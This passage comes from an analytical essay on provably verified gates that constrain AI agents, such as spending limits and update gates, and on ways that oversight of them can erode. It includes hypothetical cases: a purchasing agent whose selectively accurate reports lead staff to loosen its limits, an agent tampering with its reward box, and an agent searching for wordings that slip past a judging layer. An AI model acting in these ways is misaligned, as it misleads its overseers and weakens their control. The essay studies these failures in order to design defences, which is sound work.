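| Install a faster proof checker | Whatever it accepts has a proof the original would accept | Yes |
| Raise the limit from $80 to $95, with an approved maximum of $100 | The new limit stays within the maximum | Yes, if the maximum still stands |
| Raise the limit to $120 | The change exceeds the maximum, with an example | No |
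| Allow a new kind of action, such as signing contracts | The existing rules do not cover it | No |
| Adopt a stronger logic | In general, not that its conclusions are true | No |

A solver can compare policies only over the actions in its model, so it can miss risks from new kinds of action. If the agent gains the ability to sign contracts, the spending proof remains valid and every payment stays within the limit, but a contract could commit the company to paying thousands of dollars next year. A comparison of the two spending rules would find no difference. The update gate should therefore treat any addition to the list of possible actions as a loosening, whatever the solver finds about the rest.

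A broader specification can allow some changes that would otherwise be rejected. If the company had a rule that all commitments together must stay below $500, the agent might prove that a spending limit of $120 is compatible with it. But people would have had to choose the $500 figure, and a proposal to raise it would bring back the same problem for the $500 rule itself.

For the stored permission checks, requiring a fresh check before every action the old gate would have approved can only remove approvals, so the system could prove the new gate stricter and install it at once. In the HAWK case, however, a new signature scheme changes which signatures the gate accepts as genuine, and nobody has a proof that forging them is hard. Someone outside the system therefore has to choose the scheme, and the protection then depends partly on how independent of the system that person is.

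## Whether the gate and the AI stay separate over time

The person who chooses a new signature scheme or approves a higher spending limit may have asked the AI for advice first. A proof about the gate does not rule this out, because it takes the rules as given and treats the AI only as a source of requests. The AI, the gate and the staff who maintain it also share a network, a budget and often the same software suppliers. The AI can therefore become less separate from the gate and its staff without any breach, even if the technical isolation is perfect.

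### A boundary drawn in a model

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant state this objection in philosophical form by contrasting two agents. Alexei plays a video game that he observes only through the screen, acts on only through the controller, and can hold entirely in his mind. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same kinds of parts, and has no fixed list of inputs and outputs separating her from it. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic" and argue that the best current theories of rational agency mostly describe agents like him.

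The model behind a containment proof is also dualistic. It represents the AI only as a source of actions from a fixed set, and the $100 spending limit as a constant. In the company, staff can change the limit after reading reports, some of which the agent may have written. A more faithful model would have a limit *L*ₜ that varies with time *t*. The gate would still accept a payment only if the new total is within *L*ₜ, but the original proof does not cover how *L*ₜ changes.

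Designers can extend the proof by assuming as little about the staff as Moon and Varshney assume about the AI. They still need a ceiling that the staff can't change, because without one there is no bound to prove. Suppose the staff may set *L*ₜ to anything, but the company's bank blocks spending once the total reaches $500. Spending then stays within $500, however persuasive the agent is, as long as nobody persuades the bank to raise that limit.

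None of this shows that a physically separate gate will fail. Emmy has no well-defined inputs and outputs in general, but engineers can build a well-defined channel for one purpose. If a payment needs a key that exists only on the gate's machine, an AI that understands its surroundings perfectly still lacks the key. Demski and Garrabrant describe gaps in the theory of agency, but say that in most cases they are not trying to "draw direct lines" from those gaps to particular AI failures. They expect the dualistic picture to become less reliable as AI systems become smarter.

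A gate's separation from the AI depends on keys, cables and people, and somebody has to maintain it. An AI that can make payments only through a narrow channel can also have a wide channel for text. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a large enough environment may contain copies of the agent. For example, a company could easily run its purchasing agent on the same language model that its finance staff use to review requests for a higher spending limit.

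### AI-written proofs and specifications

An AI may also help to build the software that constrains it. In Moon and Varshney's study, Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs for the PocketFlow framework through a pipeline that was itself a PocketFlow program.

This circularity does little harm to the proofs, because Dafny rejects mistaken ones. When Dafny rejects a proof, the pipeline's repair stage may edit only the proof file, so it cannot make the proof succeed by weakening the claim. A second checker written by a different team would reduce the risk that a bug in Dafny lets a mistaken proof through.

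Specifications are harder to protect, because no checker can compare them with what people want. The model that derived the safety property for PocketFlow had no access to the code during the task. Moon and Varshney express this mathematically: given the model's weights and inputs, the property contains no further information about the implementation. But PocketFlow has been public since 2024, so the weights may contain knowledge of its code from training.

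The barrier had a modest effect when the standard template suited the workflow. Without the barrier, the specifications contained a few traces of the code, such as an extra condition and quoted source lines, but did not merely restate it. The more serious failure, the rule that applied to nothing, occurred when the template did not suit the workflow.

Moon and Varshney propose that the pipeline should generate a suitable template for each workflow. This could close that gap, but the AI would then write part of the specification that people now write. This can still work if people read the result and test it on forbidden actions. For a spending limit, that takes minutes. For a framework with dozens of kinds of action, the reviewers may want an AI to explain the specification to them, and their check would then depend on an AI too.

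### Overseers who rely on the AI

Suppose the purchasing agent also writes the monthly purchasing report. The agent says in it that the gate rejected 40 orders and that the resulting delays cost $6,000. Both figures are correct, but the agent leaves out that 35 of the orders were for things nobody needed. After reading the report, the finance staff raise the limit to $150, and the gate installs the new rule because the right people signed it.

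This can happen without a plan to deceive anyone. If the selection loop scores scripts by purchases completed over several months, it will favour those whose reports happen to lead to higher limits. *Embedded Agency* describes a similar problem with a box that issues rewards. An agent that tries to maximise the box's output has a reason to take control of it. An agent that evaluates each plan with the box as it is now has no such reason, because the present box gives a low score to plans to tamper with it.

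The company can apply this idea by scoring each script under the limit that applied when the trial began. If staff raise the limit from $100 to $150, purchases that only the new limit allows add nothing to the score, so the loop no longer rewards the reports that led to the increase. This works only if the score still measures what the company wants. Demski and Garrabrant warn that an agent rewarded for satisfying people may do better by changing what they want, for example by giving them a drug that makes them want only the drug.

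Staff also come to depend on the agent's work. If nobody else has ordered supplies for two years, few people can tell whether a rejected order mattered, and switching the agent off may stop deliveries. A gate that shuts the agent down whenever something looks wrong then becomes disruptive to keep. None of the gate experiments described earlier measured this dependence, so its size is unknown.

### Pressure for wider permissions

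A company may loosen its gate even if the AI has no influence on the decision. Managers can see what each refusal holds up, but they may never see the harm it prevented. If they raise the $100 limit by 10% every quarter, it reaches $214 after two years, even though no single increase looks large.

Review time comes under similar pressure. A team with 40 hours a week that spends two hours on each proposed rule change can review 20 a week. If the agent submits 50, the team must turn most of them away, let a backlog grow by 30 a week, or cut each review to 48 minutes. Automatically approving changes that a solver has proved stricter reduces the load, but the team must still review the remaining proposals, which all loosen something.

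Competitors add to the pressure. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to build verified software but argues that building such tools *instead of* generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. This objection is weaker against a narrow gate, because the company can keep a capable AI and restrict only some of its actions. But the company still loses business if a rival's agent is allowed to sign contracts and its own is not.

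In *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, Sawaf (2026) cites a press report about OpenAI's plan to allow adult content for users who had verified their age. According to Sawaf, safety staff objected and the company went ahead. Sawaf offers this single report as an illustration rather than as evidence. It concerns content rules, not a verified gate, but a company could also widen a gate's permissions over its safety staff's objections, with all the required signatures.

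### Changes below the layer under review

How well any of these safeguards works depends on whether people are monitoring the part that changes. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) divides a persistent AI agent into five layers: its original training, its later safety training, its written self-description, its memory, and any changes to its weights during use. Tallam argues that control fails when it relies on layers shallower than the ones that determine behaviour.

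Tallam scores how hard each layer is to govern with the formula

*g* = μ*c*(1 − *r*) / (*o* + 0.05),

where μ is how often the layer changes, *c* is how strongly it affects the rest, *r* is how easily people can reverse a change, and *o* is how well they can observe it. With Tallam's illustrative values, the self-description scores only 0.02. It changes more often than any other layer, but people can read it and restore it. Memory scores 0.61 and changes to the weights score 0.90. These are judgements expressed as numbers, not measurements.

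In a small experiment, Tallam gave a language-model agent a self-description that called for careful answers, then replaced it with one that called for quick, decisive ones. The agent built up memories from users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. A second model rated how strongly the agent's answers showed the decisive style on five tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment.

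| Condition | Decisive style |
|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 |
| Edited description, no memories | 7.0 |
| Edited description with memories | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 |

The shift from 2.0 to 7.0 was 5 points, of which 3.4 (68%) remained. The design made a result like this likely, because the stored memories recorded users asking for speed, and an agent that reads them has a reason to be quick however it is described.

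A follow-up with two other models measured how far the answers moved from the originals, without using a second model as judge. After the description was restored, an average of 78% of the change in meaning remained for one model and 80% for the other. But the memories were 50 general technical questions and answers that existed before the run, so nothing in them came from the edited description. Adding any 50 such items might have changed the answers as much. Tallam accepts that the pilot results could reflect either this or a lasting effect of the edit, and has planned a larger study.

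This problem largely doesn't affect the spending gate, because the gate doesn't inspect any of the agent's five layers and its proof holds even if all five have drifted. An update gate is more vulnerable. If it checks each new script but lets memory change freely, reinstalling an old script may not restore the old behaviour, so a rollback has to restore the memory too.

Tallam's argument can also extend to the people around a gate. A matching hash shows that the gate's code and rules are the ones people signed, but it doesn't cover less visible things, such as the reports staff rely on, their habits of approval, and the commitments the business has made. If the limit goes back to $100 after a year at $200, the contracts that assumed $200 remain. Tallam recommends comparing a system with an old baseline as well as with its previous version. In the example above, a reviewer who compares $214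 with the original $100 will notice that the limit has more than doubled, which the reviewers of the eight 10% increases missed.

### A judge outside the company

Sawaf argues that people who depend on the AI's developer cannot govern it at all, just as a football team that referees its own match isn't really refereeing. Sawaf also makes the more practical argument that whatever distorts a system's behaviour may distort its evaluation of that behaviour in the same way. Self-evaluation can be reliable only if the evaluator is trivially independent, like a thermostat that measures a room, or if it fails independently of the system.

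Sawaf proposes a judgement layer that is separate from the AI but connected to it while it runs, because a completely isolated judge who sees only published results learns of harm after it happens. Everything that passes between the AI and its users would go through this layer. It would be accountable to a body other than the AI's operator, apply rules written by governments, and keep its decisions open to inspection. Sawaf has not built or tested the layer and leaves its technical design to a later paper.

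This argument conflates the gate's independence from the agent with its independence from the company. The spending gate is independent of the agent because its arithmetic doesn't change when the agent drifts, even if the company owns both. A gate the company imposes on itself still blocks payments, whether or not one calls that governance. The case for an outside body is much stronger for rule changes, because the company is then judging a request from which it expects to profit.

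A connected layer would also have weaknesses. If it judges the meaning of what the AI writes, it is a learned model, and the AI can search for wordings that pass. If it runs on a model from the same developer as the AI, or one trained on similar data, it may make the same mistakes as the AI even though a different institution operates it.

### Signatures, delays and capability limits

Wang and colleagues describe the most detailed institutional safeguards among the designs discussed here. Specialists in the field write the rules and a public authority approves them, while engineers build the module that enforces them. The rules and the module have separate signing keys and terminals, and a rule change can require signatures from any *M* of *N* authorised people.

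Rule-writers and engineers are less separate than they look, because officials write in something close to ordinary language and an interpreter that the engineers built translates their text into formal rules. Unless someone tests the translation, an official can sign a sentence without knowing exactly what the machine will enforce.

Several signatures help most when the signers make different mistakes. Suppose three people must all approve a change, and each overlooks a harmful one 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will overlook it 0.1% of the time. Now suppose they all read the same AI-written summary, which is misleading in 5% of cases and then fools everyone. The chance that the harmful change passes is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%. Adding more signers who read the same summary cannot bring it below 5%. It would help more to have one signer decide from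 the gate's own log, which the agent cannot edit, before reading the summary.

Designers can also delay every change that loosens the gate, perhaps by 30 days, and let changes that tighten it take effect at once. The delay gives others time to object and weakens the case for approving a change in a hurry, but it achieves nothing if nobody looks at the proposal. It should apply only to loosening. Tallam treats slow intervention as a risk in itself, because the longer a bad change stays in force, the more other things come to depend on it.

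A further safeguard is to keep the AI's capabilities below those the gate was designed for. *Embedded Agency* recommends that a design should not rely on one part outsmarting another without a strong reason to think it always can. The spending gate's arithmetic doesn't depend on outsmarting the AI, but the reviewers and the engineers who look for gaps in the trusted base do. A company could therefore run each version for a fixed period and require new tests of the whole arrangement before extending it or installing a more capable version. The company would have to measure capability well and accept a delay when a better model becomes available.

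### Dickson's critique and the replies

All these safeguards assume that a proof about the gate is worth protecting. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) challenges the broader claim, made by Tegmark and Omohundro and in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, that proofs could guarantee good outcomes in the physical world. Dickson's main example is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that it was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

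Dickson raises five difficulties:

- Proofs apply to symbols, and a model of the physical world is only an approximation of it.
- The worst AI threats involve bodies, minds and societies, which are too complex to model precisely.
- Even a good model needs data about the starting conditions that nobody can collect. A map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.
- AI may help to find proofs, but there is less reason to expect timely help with models and specifications.
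- A proof about a machine doesn't show that the machine in front of the user is the one in the proof.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) answers the first three by distinguishing accuracy from exactness. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without including every molecule or the exact starting state. Such a model is a *sound over-approximation*, which means it allows for everything that can happen and perhaps some things that can't. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a cautious backup controller when they disagree. In one arrangement, the verifier only has to prove that the backup could still recover from whatever the advanced controller does in the next few moments.

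Martinez Suñe replies to Dickson that the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of 0%, since a specification can limit the probability of harm. This corrects Dickson's description, but a proof that this probability is at most 1% still depends on a sound model, so the first difficulty remains.

A commenter on Ammann's post calls it "risible" to expect sound models that are also precise enough to be useful. Whether that is realistic depends on what is being modelled. Engineers can bound a temperature, but another commenter asks how anyone could soundly over-approximate human psychology, or specify that an AI will not exploit it. A proof that the agent's reports will never mislead the finance staff would need such a model of psychology. The first commenter also says monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This is mistaken, because the guarantee holds only if the model is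 correct, and the monitor checks that condition.

A commenter on Dickson's article objects that Dickson argues against broader claims than some of the proposals make. One proposal is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make any pathogen on a list, and proving this doesn't require simulating the human body. The narrower claim is much easier to prove, but people then have to decide whether the list is long enough. Similarly, a gate's designers may prove that spending stays within a limit but leave the people who chose the limit to judge whether it is adequate.

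Events since 2024 support both halves of Dickson's distinction about AI assistance. Moon and Varshney's study shows that models now write proofs that once took specialists months, while the rule that applied to nothing came from the specification. Dickson's last difficulty applies fully to gates. Signed software and a security chip can show which program a controller loaded, but a customer who uses an agent over the internet cannot inspect the controller and has to trust the provider or an independent inspector.

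### Which objections defeat the argument

An objection defeats the four-premise argument if it shows that a premise is false in a way the designers cannot repair. Most of the objections above show only that the premises are harder to maintain. Designers can have an independent program check AI-written proofs, and people can test AI-written specifications. A rollback can include the agent's memory, and inspectors can compare the running machine with the verified design. Premises 2 and 3 need continuing maintenance as well as a proof because the AI and the gate share a world, but sharing a world does not by itself make any premise false.

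The AI's influence on its overseers is a more serious problem. If the people who can loosen the rules rely on the AI for information, optimisation can change the rules by influencing them, and premise 2 fails. Independent evidence, signatures and delays make this less likely, but they cannot restore a guarantee that holds whatever the AI does, because nobody has a proof about what people will sign. The designers can still prove the weaker claim that the system stays within the current rules until a specified set of people changes them, and within any ceiling those people cannot raise.

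A company could avoid this by making the rules permanent, but it could not then correct them when a new kind of payment or permission made them inadequate. The risk would move from premise 2 to premise 4.

Dickson's critique refutes the claim that a proof about software can by itself guarantee good outcomes in the world, but the argument for gates does not make that claim. The critique does not apply to a proved limit on payments unless someone presents the limit as proof that the purchases are harmless. Competition does not make the argument invalid either. A company that removes its gate to keep up with a rival no longer satisfies the premises, and the argument does not predict that companies will keep their gates.
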